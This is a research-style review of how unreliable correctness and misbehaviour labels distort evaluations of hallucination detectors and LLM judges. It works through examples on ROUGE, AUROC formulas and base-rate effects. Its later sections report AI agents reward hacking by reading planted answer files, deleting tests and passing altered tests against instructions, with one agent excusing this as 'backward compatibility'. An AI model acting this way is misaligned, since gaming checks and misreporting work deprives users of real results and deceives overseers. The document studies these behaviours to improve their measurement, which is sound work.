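Even when a model's answers to two prompts contradict each other, the difference may be partly random. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, recorded models' answers to neutral questions and then asked again under pressure. Treating a changed answer alone as evidence of sycophancy produced many apparent cases that probably came from ordinary variation between runs. The labels counted only changes towards the user's view, although a hint can also move answers away from it. Repeated sampling could help by showing how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same.

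Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a higher standard for strategic deception in *From Hallucination to Scheming*. They look for evidence that the model has an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and chooses its output for that reason. One way to test for this is to change the incentive to deceive and see whether the behaviour changes too. Wu and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, adding a user's "strong intuition" that the chain was complete. The models leaned further towards inventing links, but the behaviour score, which is supposed to show that a model knows its answer is wrong, barely changed. The score depended mainly on the length of the chain, as would be expected if the models lacked the ability to answer correctly.

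## Wrong correctness labels in hallucination benchmarks

The missing-link puzzles have exact answers, so the dispute is only about why a model got them wrong. In most hallucination benchmarks, the correctness labels themselves can be wrong, because a person or program has to judge whether a freely worded reply matches a reference answer and sometimes gets it wrong. AUROC compares a detector's scores with these labels, so labeling errors change the AUROC even when the detector stays the same.

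### Four ways to label an answer

The method that takes the least compute is **word overlap**, which counts the words shared by the model's answer and the reference answer. ROUGE-L, a score designed for summaries, is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. The length of this sequence is divided by the number of words in the model's answer to get the precision P, and by the number of words in the reference to get the recall R. The two combine into F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Researchers usually count an answer as correct if F1 reaches 0.3 or 0.5.

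*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) gives an example of how this fails. A model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813". Only one of the reply's 12 words matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1, and F1 is 2/13, or about 0.15. ROUGE-L therefore labels a correct answer as wrong. When the reference is a single word, a correct answer of n words scores 2/(n + 1), which is below 0.3 for any answer of six or more words.

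Word overlap can also mark a false answer as correct. If the reference says a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had "24 episodes" and the model says "23 episodes", half the words match and F1 is 0.5. Using recall alone removes the penalty for long answers, but then a model can pass by listing several answers, one of them right. Some errors come from the software. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2025) reports that a widely used implementation of BLEU, a related score, returns 0 if either text has fewer than four words, so a model that answers "Paris" when the reference is "Paris" gets no credit.

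**Similarity models** convert both texts to embeddings and measure how close they are. They can match "elevation" with "relief", which mean much the same thing on a topographic map, where ROUGE-L finds no match. But they can also rate "23 episodes" and "24 episodes" as similar, because the topic and wording are close. Researchers also have to choose how similar two texts must be to count as a match. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) found that the best threshold varied between question sets, and that a poor one could give almost every answer the same label.

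*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) labelled answers using AlignScore, a small language model trained to judge whether one text agrees with another. Santilli and colleagues found that AlignScore agreed with people about as well as a prompted LLM judge did. But Ielanskyi and colleagues found that it ranked detectors differently from every other labelling method they tried, though they suspect that better settings would help.

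**LLM judges.** *DRIFT* (2026) uses GPT-4o to check each answer against the reference, much as Farquhar and colleagues did with GPT-4. A judge can easily handle the *Pride and Prejudice* answer, but it still depends on the reference. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and found obvious faults in most of them. One asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are, and its only accepted answer is "(Wild) at", probably a garbled "Wild Cat". A judge comparing "small wild cats" with this reference must either guess the intended answer or reject a true one.

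Human labels can also be wrong if annotators are told to judge answers only against the reference. Santilli and colleagues collected four human labels for each of 450 answers, but told the annotators to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether the answer meant the same as the reference. All four annotators could follow these instructions carefully and still reject a true answer because it differed from the reference.

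*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes factual correctness from agreement with the reference, which it calls "reference faithfulness." It found that automated methods agreed with a human annotator substantially less than two human annotators agreed with each other. When labels came close to strict matching, most of their errors were factually correct answers marked as hallucinations. A benchmark therefore needs to specify whether its labels record reference faithfulness or factual correctness before anyone can check them.

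### What changed when a judge replaced ROUGE

Janiak and colleagues measured how much the choice of labelling method matters for detectors. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, and labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge. Three people then independently labelled 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers and agreed well with one another (kappa = 0.799).

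People marked 70 of the 200 answers wrong. The judge and ROUGE each rejected 95.7% of these, but they differed in how many correct answers they also rejected. The published rates correspond to the following counts.

| | LLM judge | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Answers labelled wrong | 91 | 167 |
| Wrong according to people | 67 | 67 |
| Correct according to people | 24 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.736 | 0.401 |
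| Kappa with the human labels | 0.723 | 0.142 |

Janiak and colleagues chose these 200 answers to study how ROUGE fails, and deliberately included cases in which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Not all 200 can be such cases, although an appendix describes them that way, because two methods that always disagree could not both catch 95.7% of the wrong answers. The set still overrepresents disagreements, so 0.401 probably understates ROUGE's precision in ordinary use. ROUGE's precision against the judge's labels, averaged over all three question sets, was 0.629 for Mistral and 0.728 for Llama when the prompt contained no worked examples.

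That is still low enough to distort a benchmark. Without examples in the prompt, Mistral answered 7.8% of NQ-Open correctly according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge. Adding five short examples brought the two scores closer, to 20.9% and 35.8%, probably because the model copied the examples' format and gave shorter answers.

The judge sorted answers into correct, incorrect and refused, and the researchers counted refusals as hallucinations. Llama refused to answer 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions when its prompt included examples. But a refusal is not a false statement. If the model refuses on all ten runs, its semantic entropy is 0, and the benchmark wrongly records a missed hallucination.

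The next table gives AUROCs for Mistral prompted without worked examples, averaged over the three question sets. Perplexity here measures how improbable the answer's tokens were, on average, under the probabilities the model assigned. EigenScore measures how much the model's internal representations vary across its sampled answers.

| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 |
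| EigenScore | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length of one answer | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Semantic entropy's score fell by 0.07, much less than the others, and it moved ahead of EigenScore. A researcher choosing a detector for Mistral would therefore have picked a different one depending on the labels. On Llama, semantic entropy's score barely changed, from 0.751 to 0.760.

Janiak and colleagues' headline figure, a 45.9% drop, comes from perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. They divided the difference, 0.268, by the lower score. Relative to the starting score, the drop is 31%. It is more useful to compare both scores with chance, an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity's apparent advantage over chance shrank by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

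The last row of the table shows how well answer length alone detects wrong answers. With ROUGE labels, length outperformed every detector in the study on Mistral. Most of that success disappeared with the judge's labels, but some remained because wrong answers did tend to be longer. When the prompt included examples, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral with judge labels, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.694 for EigenScore. On Llama, length scored 0.721, semantic entropy 0.773 and EigenScore 0.747. Length was therefore competitive with more complex detectors, although semantic entropy kept a small lead on average. Any proposed detector of misbehaviour needs to be compared with a similarly crude baseline, since deceptive and honest transcripts may also differ in length.

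### Label errors unrelated to the detector's score

The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the errors are related to the detector's scores. If they aren't, the observed AUROC is simple to calculate. Let A be the AUROC that perfect labels would give, a the share of "bad" labels that are right, and b the share of "good" labels that are right. The observed AUROC is the probability that a random case labelled bad scores higher than a random case labelled good. Each of the two labels can be right or wrong, which gives four possibilities. The example uses A = 0.80, a = 0.8 and b = 0.9.

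| What the pair really contains | Probability | Chance that the "bad" case scores higher | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad and a good case, as labelled | ab = 0.72 | A = 0.80 | 0.576 |
| Two bad cases | a(1 − b) = 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| Two good cases | (1 − a)b = 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| A good and a bad case, the wrong way round | (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.02 | 1 − A = 0.20 | 0.004 |

The products add up to 0.71. When both cases are of the same kind, the detector can only be right by luck, with a probability of 0.5. When both labels are wrong, ranking the cases correctly counts as a mistake.

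To get the general formula, write A as 0.5 + (A − 0.5). The four probabilities sum to 1, so the 0.5 carries straight through. The remainder, A − 0.5, counts positively in the first row, negatively in the last and not at all in between, so its multiplier is ab − (1 − a)(1 − b), which simplifies to a + b − 1. Therefore

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

In the example, 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 is again 0.71. Santilli and colleagues derive the same result in a longer form.

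The multiplier depends only on the labels, so it shrinks every detector's distance from 0.5 by the same factor. With enough data, the better detector still scores higher, provided a + b is greater than 1. If a + b equals 1, the labels carry no information and every detector scores 0.5. If researchers estimate a and b from a human check, they can recover the true distance from 0.5 by dividing the observed distance by a + b − 1, which here gives 0.21/0.7 = 0.3. Nothing in the derivation is specific to hallucinations, so it applies equally to labels of misbehaviour, where a can be much lower because bad cases are rare.

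Ielanskyi and colleagues consider the case where bad and good cases are equally common and each label flips with probability p. Then a and b are both 1 − p, and the formula becomes A(1 − 2p) + p. If 10% of labels were randomly wrong, a perfect detector would score 0.90. Two detectors with true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.90 would score 0.86 and 0.82, and a small test set might no longer separate them.

Random errors can't explain the Mistral results, because the detectors in the table scored higher with ROUGE's labels than with the judge's. ROUGE's labels agreed less well with people, so random errors in them should have pulled every detector's AUROC closer to 0.5. In the 200 answers that people checked, a + b − 1 was about 0.71 for the judge and 0.31 for ROUGE. If the errors were random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score about 0.71 with the judge's labels and 0.59 with ROUGE's. The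 way those answers were selected makes the exact numbers unreliable, but it's clear that ROUGE's labels should have given the lower scores.

### Label errors that follow the detector's score

A detector's score can rise when the labels get worse if the detector and the labelling method react to the same irrelevant feature. For example, in a hypothetical set of 100 answers, length has nothing to do with truth, but the labelling method marks every long answer wrong, as ROUGE does with one-word references.

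| Answers | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 25 | correct |
| Short and wrong | 25 | wrong |
| Long and correct | 25 | wrong |
| Long and wrong | 25 | wrong |

Now suppose a detector only flags long answers. Its true AUROC is 0.5. But all 25 answers labelled correct are short, while 50 of the 75 labelled wrong are long. The answer labelled wrong is longer than the one labelled correct in two thirds of pairs, and they tie in the other third. Ties count as half, so the observed AUROC is 2/3 + 1/6, or 0.83.

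A second detector has a true AUROC of 0.80 and ignores length, so the label errors are unrelated to its score and the formula applies. With a = 50/75 and b = 1, its measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.70, so the useless first detector appears better. A third detector that rated short answers as more likely to be hallucinated would be as useless as the first, but its measured AUROC would be 0.17. Collecting more answers would not correct these figures, because the same labelling errors would recur.

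Santilli and colleagues found this effect in published evaluation methods. They tested eight ways of estimating uncertainty with seven ways of labelling answers, on four models and four question sets. One common estimate multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and treats a low product as a sign of uncertainty. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.73 for a three-token answer and 0.28 for a 12-token answer, so the longer answer is rated more uncertain even though its tokens are just as probable. A labelling method that also penalises length will tend to agree with this estimate because of their shared bias, even if the longer answers are correct.

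Changing only the labelling method changed the ranking of the eight estimates. Baselines that used only length were competitive under most word-overlap and embedding labels, but came last under LLM-judge labels. Janiak and colleagues found that length remained competitive under judge labels, possibly because they asked for answers "as briefly as possible", whereas Santilli and colleagues asked for a complete sentence. A long answer to a prompt that asks for a brief one may be a sign that the model lacks the answer, and that sign would be weaker when every answer has to be a sentence.

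Semantic entropy scores also correlated with answer length in the study by Janiak and colleagues, at 0.436 on Llama and 0.631 on Mistral. EigenScore's correlations were higher, at 0.826 and 0.894, which fits its larger fall in measured performance when the judge replaced ROUGE. These correlations don't prove that either detector measures only length, because wrong answers in the study were also longer.

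Length is the easiest shared feature to find, but there may be others. Santilli and colleagues suggest that unusual words could both raise a model's uncertainty and reduce overlap with the reference. The grouping and marking models can also make the same mistakes, as in the BSkyB example. A judge's preference for certain writing styles could also interact with a detector that asks the model to state its confidence. This last possibility matters for misalignment research, where a detector and a judge may both react to an evasive tone, whether or not the model did anything wrong.

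Researchers can also make a detector look better, on purpose or by accident, through their choice of labelling method. Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each of 14 detectors ranked in the top three across their question-answering experiments, first using labels averaged over several LLM judges and then using the labels most favourable to that detector. The rate of top-three rankings rose from 12.5% to 44.4% for perplexity, and from 12.5% to 33.3% for semantic entropy without length normalisation. Publishing the labelling method and its threshold before running the comparison would remove most of the freedom to choose favourable labels.

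### Averaging over judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose using several LLM judges when answers can't be marked exactly. The judges differ in model, prompt and random draw. They compute a detector's AUROC separately with each judge's labels and report the mean. With one judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC was up to 0.04, so a 95% interval would extend about 0.08 either way, which is as large as many of the differences between published detectors. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. All the judging in their study cost about $40.

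The halving of the spread doesn't show whether the judges share a bias. The spread was estimated by drawing repeatedly at random from a fixed pool of 14 judge results, and the standard deviation of an average of four independent draws is always half that of a single draw. If all the judges reject a true answer because the reference is garbled, averaging leaves the error in place.

Averaging AUROCs across judges also doesn't undo the pull towards 0.5, because each judge's random errors have already lowered its AUROC. Combining the judges' labels before computing the AUROC could help. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. Real judges probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Disagreement among the judges can still help find faulty questions, which is how Ielanskyi and colleagues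 found "(Wild) at".

Their other proposals avoid comparing an answer with a reference. Unit tests can decide whether code works, and a program can check whether a text meets stated constraints. On these constrained texts, most judges ranked the detectors quite differently from the exact check, because a valid answer may look nothing like the reference. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, came close to the exact check's ranking. Researchers can also give a model questions that have no answer, or shuffle the words of the passage it has to read, and test whether its uncertainty rises. They know the label because they made the change themselves.

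Finally, Ielanskyi and colleagues combine the results with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Each pairing of a model and a dataset counts as a game, and the detector with the higher AUROC wins. No detector ranked first on every type of task. Elo ratings make a large set of results easier to read, but they don't correct errors in the labels used to compute the AUROCs.

### A benchmark with exact labels

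*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) takes exact marking further. Its benchmark, SALT, generates tasks that each have one correct long answer, which a program computes in advance. The six main tasks are multiplying matrices, computing the Kronecker product of matrices, predicting the output of code, deducing the truth values of logical variables, listing all the words of a given category in a passage, and writing the complement of a DNA sequence. A program splits the answer into small units, such as one number in a matrix, and marks each by exact comparison, without a person or judge.

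The paper tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Confidence scores separated correct from incorrect lines better than they separated correct from incorrect single units. Within a single answer, many models' AUROCs for single units were between 0.45 and 0.7, so some were no better than chance. Reasoning made answers more accurate but made confidence scores worse at ranking correct output above incorrect output. The study's design rules out noisy labels as the cause of these weak results. With ordinary labels, an AUROC of 0.6 could mean that the detector is poor, or that it is good but many of the labels are wrong.

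Exact labels still depend on a decision about what counts as correct. SALT compares units by position. If a model should list "cat, dog, horse" and writes "dog, horse", both words count as errors because they are in the wrong positions. When Amit and colleagues aligned matching units before comparing them, measured accuracy rose, especially on the logic task. They kept the strict rule because a correct number in the wrong cell of a matrix is still a mistake. That makes sense for matrices, but a user who only wanted to know which animals were in the passage might not count "dog" and "horse" as errors.

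SALT also covers a narrow range of errors. Its tasks test calculation and careful copying more than world knowledge, and its ranking of confidence measures agreed only weakly with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test. Amit and colleagues did not run semantic entropy or any other method that compares repeated answers, so the performance of these methods on long answers with exact labels is still unknown.

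Some tests for misaligned behaviour could use the same design, for example by checking a coding model's reports against its test log. The labels would be exact, but they would record only whether a report was false, not whether the model misread the log or meant to mislead.

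## Misbehaviour labels assigned by judges

An AI agent here means a model that works through a task by running commands on a computer. Suppose an agent finds a file containing the answers, copies them and reports success. Researchers could label several things about that run, and each label needs different evidence.

| Question about the agent | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Did it open the file? | The computer's record of file access |
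| Was its report candid enough? | A reader who applies a written standard of candour |
| Did it intend to deceive the user? | Inference from its behaviour in many situations |

A label for whether the model opened the file is close to an answer key. A label for whether the model was candid depends on how people interpret the standard for candour, and there is no answer key for what the model intended.

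### Cheating that a log can settle

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, built a test for reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks in a way that defeats its purpose. For each of 89 command-line tasks, they placed a folder with the reference solution and the test files in the agent's workspace. Monitoring software logged every time the agent read or changed the planted files, so nobody had to interpret a transcript.

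The experiment tested five agents with different warnings, in 2,225 runs in all. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs without a warning, in 15.9% after a general warning against unintended solutions, and in none when it was told not to read the folder. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7%, 59.8% and 16.3% of runs under the same three conditions.

Every flag in the log corresponds to a real access, but an agent that cheats in some other way counts as honest. Roth and colleagues therefore call their rates a lower bound. When the log is used to label agents, its "honest" labels are less reliable than its flags.

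The same label in the log also covers quite different conduct. On one task, with no warning in the prompt, Gemini set out to copy the logic of the reference solution. On the same task, Claude Opus 5 read a test file containing that solution, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without it. Both runs count as hacks, so telling them apart requires judging the reports.

Someone also has to decide which events count as misconduct. *ANTE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes a screen that flagged every command touching a test file. It flagged 2,442 commands, none of which was reward hacking. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found a similar problem with a detector for edits to test files. Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted the test file on about 3% of their well-specified programming problems, but its solutions were correct. They think the model had probably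 learned to tidy up after itself.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) get their labels from the task itself. They alter a program's tests to contradict its written specification, for example by changing an expected output from 2 to 3, and tell the agent to follow the specification. If the agent's program passes the altered tests, the agent must have broken that instruction.

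These benchmarks measure different acts, and results on one don't carry over to the others, so an exact label for one act is a poor estimate of a model's general tendency to cheat. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on the other two benchmarks, and the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks and on at most 2% of the *EvilGenie* ones. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted files but least often on the impossible tasks.

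Cheating that can be verified is still very useful for testing judges. Zhong and colleagues gave two Claude models transcripts of successful cheating and asked whether the transcripts contained cheating. The judges caught 86% to 89% of it on short algorithmic problems but only 42% to 65% on repairs to large software projects. A judge missed one case in which the agent had defended its change as "backward compatibility", which sounded reasonable but contradicted the task.

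### Conduct judged against a written standard

Most misbehaviour leaves no such record, so researchers write a standard and ask an LLM judge to apply it. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, wrote rules against chatbot behaviour that fosters unhealthy attachment, such as unearned flattery or posing as a replacement for human company. Their benchmark has 969 opening messages based on real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 judges the replies using 3,147 checks, each for whether a reply breaks a particular rule.

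To validate the judge, six people labelled 90 replies, with two people labelling each one. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), nearly as often as they agreed with each other (88.9%, kappa 0.76).

A second study used 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules, and its results varied more between rules. Overall kappa was 0.65 between the judge and people, and 0.73 between people. On flattery, two people agreed on 90% of replies, but Claude agreed with people on only 70%, and the other two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 65%. An average over all the rules hides this weakness, which matters to anyone studying flattery.

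Au and Noronha (2026) had more trouble with the human labels in *Beyond Social Pressure*. They challenge a model's position with a philosophical argument, and GPT-4o judges whether the model held its ground, gave way partly or gave way fully. With the last two categories merged, two people agreed on 70% of 30 answers, a kappa of only 0.395. The judge's agreement with people on 152 answers was higher, at a kappa of 0.514. This doesn't show that the judge is better than a person, because the human figure has a rough 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.73, and the judge's kappa on the same 30 answers was 0.405 to 0.469. Au and Noronha attribute most of the disagreement to answers near the boundary between holding firm and giving way partly.

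Agreement is much higher when the label concerns something plainly visible in the text. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) asked 16 models to help with scientific misconduct, such as fabricating data, and had judges decide whether each model refused. Three people audited 1,000 responses.

| Study | What the label records | Kappa between people | Kappa of judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
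| Huang and colleagues, first check | Breach of a rule on social behaviour | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Huang and colleagues, second check | The same, with equal numbers for each rule | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Au and Noronha | Giving way to a philosophical challenge | 0.395 | 0.514 |
| Meguimtsop and colleagues | Refusal of a request for misconduct | 0.852 to 0.894 | 0.857 and 0.868 |

The gaps between these studies are probably due more to the labels than to the judges. A refusal is easy to recognise, but deciding whether praise is excessive requires judging how much praise the user's message deserved.

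Choosing which cases to include also changes the figures. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) judged answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Given detailed instructions, GPT-4o mini flagged 986 of 1,098 misaligned answers (a sensitivity of 0.90) and passed 2,006 of 2,258 aligned ones (a specificity of 0.89). These figures exclude answers that people had labelled "partially aligned". On 711 of those, GPT-4o mini classified 62.3% as misaligned, while another judge, Fanar, classified 90.8% as aligned. Real transcripts include borderline cases, for which the result depends heavily on the choice of judge.

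For the same reason, researchers should compare violation rates only when the same judge produced them. Huang and colleagues had all three judges mark the same replies from 26 models. The judges ranked the models almost identically (rank correlations of at least 0.96), but Claude Opus 5.5 broke 28.5% of the rules according to Claude Opus 4.6 and 41.2% according to GPT-5.4. The researchers had revised the wording of the rules until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading, so other judges may well apply that wording differently.

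### What agreement with people leaves open

High agreement shows that the judge interprets the standard much as the annotators do, but not that their interpretation is right. Raad and colleagues asked models whether police should patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily on the basis of crime statistics, and labelled an unqualified yes as misaligned because it reproduces discriminatory policing. Someone could accept the Declaration and still dispute that label. The two annotators agreed closely (a weighted kappa of 0.801 on 270 answers), but they had written the questions themselves, so they were likely to share an interpretation.

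Critics can at least argue from the text when a label applies a written standard, but when it concerns motive, annotators and judge may all be guessing from the same transcript, and they can all be wrong in the same way. A similar problem appeared in a side experiment by Huang and colleagues, who showed seven people pairs of messages, one from a real user and one rewritten by a model, and asked which was real. The people chose correctly only 29% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A judge that matched their choices perfectly would also have been right 29% of the time. The researchers knew this only because they had a record of who wrote each message, and no such record exists for a model's reasons.

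Zhong and colleagues don't claim to know whether the agent that appealed to backward compatibility made up an excuse or misunderstood the task, but they do know that it broke the specification.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, go further and argue that many of the hacks they recorded were deliberate. They planted answers and exploitable bugs in text games. Some models acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them, and a model that had cheated once in a series of games almost always cheated again. Both observations make pure accident less likely. But the models kept the record of earlier games in memory, so they may have been copying an early success. Repeated cheating is good evidence of a disposition to cheat, but that disposition needn't involve a plan to deceive. Roth and colleagues concede that an agent may open a file out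 of curiosity or trigger a bug without noticing it.

To label a statement a lie, a judge would also have to establish whether the model believed it. Researchers can partly control what the model believes by training it themselves.

### When misconduct is rare

Even a label for plain conduct can be badly unreliable if the conduct is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 transcripts contain misconduct, and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98.

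| | Misconduct | No misconduct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 flags (31%) are right. Honest transcripts outnumber dishonest ones 99 to 1, so even the judge's low error rate on them produces more false flags than correct ones. If the judge's specificity were 0.89, as GPT-4o mini's was on the human-rights answers, only about 8% of flags would be right.

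Now suppose researchers use these labels to test a detector whose true AUROC is 0.80. The formula for label errors unrelated to the detector's score needs the share of "bad" labels that are right, here 0.3125, and the share of "good" labels that are right, 0.9990. The detector will appear to score

0.5 + (0.80 − 0.5)(0.3125 + 0.9990 − 1) = 0.59

Nothing is wrong with the detector. The same judge would have lowered its measured score only slightly on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad cases.

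| Base rate of misconduct | Share of transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are right | Apparent AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 98% | 0.77 |
| 10% | 10.8% | 83% | 0.75 |
| 1% | 2.88% | 31% | 0.59 |
| 0.1% | 2.09% | 4% | 0.51 |

Kappa also depends on the base rate. Measured against the truth, this judge has a kappa of 0.88 in a balanced sample and 0.46 when the base rate is 1%. Validation studies usually include many bad cases, because a random sample would contain too few, so their kappas can be much higher than the same judge's kappa in everyday use.

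Having people review the flags would fix most of the problem. If reviewers correctly cleared the 198 false alarms, every remaining "bad" label would be right and the apparent AUROC would return to almost exactly 0.80. They would need to read 288 transcripts instead of 10,000. This still assumes that the detector scores the ten missed cases like ordinary transcripts. Gabor and colleagues did roughly this, reviewing all 27 solutions that any of their automated methods flagged and only spot-checking the rest. That gives a good count of false alarms but little information about missed cases, and with only 12 confirmed hacks they could hardly tell the best judges apart.

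### Recovering the rate from the flags

Sometimes researchers only want to know how common the misconduct is. The share of transcripts flagged is 2.88%, nearly three times the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests. Flags come from bad cases the judge catches and good cases it wrongly flags, so

flagged share = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

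Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.0288 − 0.02)/0.88, which is exactly 0.01. The correction recovers the rate without identifying which flags are right.

The correction works only if researchers know the judge's error rates on the transcripts being studied, and for rare misconduct a small mistake about specificity ruins the estimate. If the true specificity were 0.97 and researchers still assumed 0.98, the judge would flag 3.87% of transcripts and the corrected rate would be 2.1%, about twice the true rate of 1%. If it were 0.99, the corrected rate would be −0.1%, which is impossible. Mistakes about sensitivity matter less but can still be serious. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 on short problems might have only 0.50 on large software projects, much like the judges that Zhong and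 colleagues tested. If researchers still assumed 0.90, the corrected rate would be about 0.5%, half the true rate.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, apply the correction to LLM judges and work out how uncertain it is. Write p for the base rate, q for the flagged share, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate (1 − specificity). If the judge marks M transcripts, and people have confirmed n₁ bad and n₀ good cases on which to measure its errors, then

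variance ≈ [q(1 − q)/M + p²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/n₀] / (s − f)²

With 10,000 judged transcripts, 100 confirmed bad cases and 1,000 confirmed good ones, the standard error is 0.53 percentage points, so a 95% interval around the estimate of 1% would include zero. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the last term, the judge's false alarms, so judging more transcripts can't remove it.

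People could instead label 1,100 randomly chosen transcripts and ignore the judge, which would give a smaller standard error of 0.30 points. Collecting 100 confirmed bad cases would also take a lot of searching, since a random sample of 10,000 transcripts contains only about that many. For estimating a low rate, a judge this good may be less useful than a simple random audit.

Choi and colleagues reached a similar result on ordinary exam questions. Eight models judged one another's answers, and calibrating the judge would have needed fewer human labels than direct auditing in only six of the 56 pairings. Many judges had high overall accuracy but were too willing to accept wrong answers. Overall accuracy is even less informative for rare misconduct. In the example, the judge is right 97.9% of the time, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

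### Mistakes the judge and the detector share

The apparent AUROC of 0.59 depends on the judge's errors being unrelated to the detector's scores. That is doubtful if the judge and the detector read the same transcript or are built on the same model, because an evasive tone could then mislead both.

Suppose the 198 honest transcripts that the judge wrongly flags are the evasive-sounding ones, and the detector ranks them above other honest transcripts in 90% of pairs. Of the flagged transcripts, 31.25% contain misconduct and 68.75% do not. If the detector is useless at finding real misconduct, with a true AUROC of 0.50, its apparent score (leaving aside the ten missed cases) is about

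0.3125 × 0.50 + 0.6875 × 0.90 = 0.78

A useful detector whose errors were independent of the judge's scored 0.59 on the same labels, so researchers relying on these scores would choose the wrong detector. The problem is worse when misbehaviour is rare, because most of the cases the detector has to predict are then the judge's false alarms.

There is little evidence on whether judges share errors. Huang and colleagues tested whether judges favour models from their own company. Claude Opus 4.6 was more lenient than GPT-5.4 towards every model, and the gap was 5.6 percentage points wider for Anthropic's models than for the others. Most models with few violations got similar treatment whoever made them, but a difference of about 4 points remained for the Claude Opus models. Meguimtsop and colleagues found at most a one-point effect of this kind on refusals. Their two judges also agreed with each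 other more closely (a kappa of 0.942) than either did with people, which shared errors could explain. But the comparison between judges covers 20,548 responses and the comparison with people only the 1,000 audited ones, so the difference could instead come from easier cases in the larger set.

None of this measures errors that the judge and the detector share. To check for them, researchers could take transcripts that people have confirmed as honest and compare the detector's scores for those the judge wrongly flagged with its scores for the rest. If the wrongly flagged transcripts score higher, the detector's apparent AUROC is inflated. Giving the judge evidence that the detector never sees, such as a file-access log, should reduce these shared errors.

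### Combining imperfect labels

All these corrections treat the human labels as true, but people make mistakes too. One remedy is to weight each person's vote by their reliability. If annotators err independently and each has a fixed accuracy p, the best weight is ln(p/(1 − p)). An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, compared with 0.85 for one who is right 70% of the time. Suppose the better annotator reports misconduct and two of the weaker ones see none. The weighted sum is 2.20 − 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.50. If half of all cases involve misconduct, the probability of misconduct in this one is 62%. If only 1% do, it is 1.6%.

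This version assumes that an annotator is equally accurate on good and bad cases, which is rarely true for misconduct. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates separate error rates for the two kinds of case, without an answer key. It starts with a provisional label for each case, such as the majority vote, and estimates each annotator's error rates against those labels. It then uses the error rates to revise the labels, and repeats both steps until little changes.

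The method learns whatever the annotators have in common. If they all mistake an evasive tone for dishonesty, it will rate them all as accurate.

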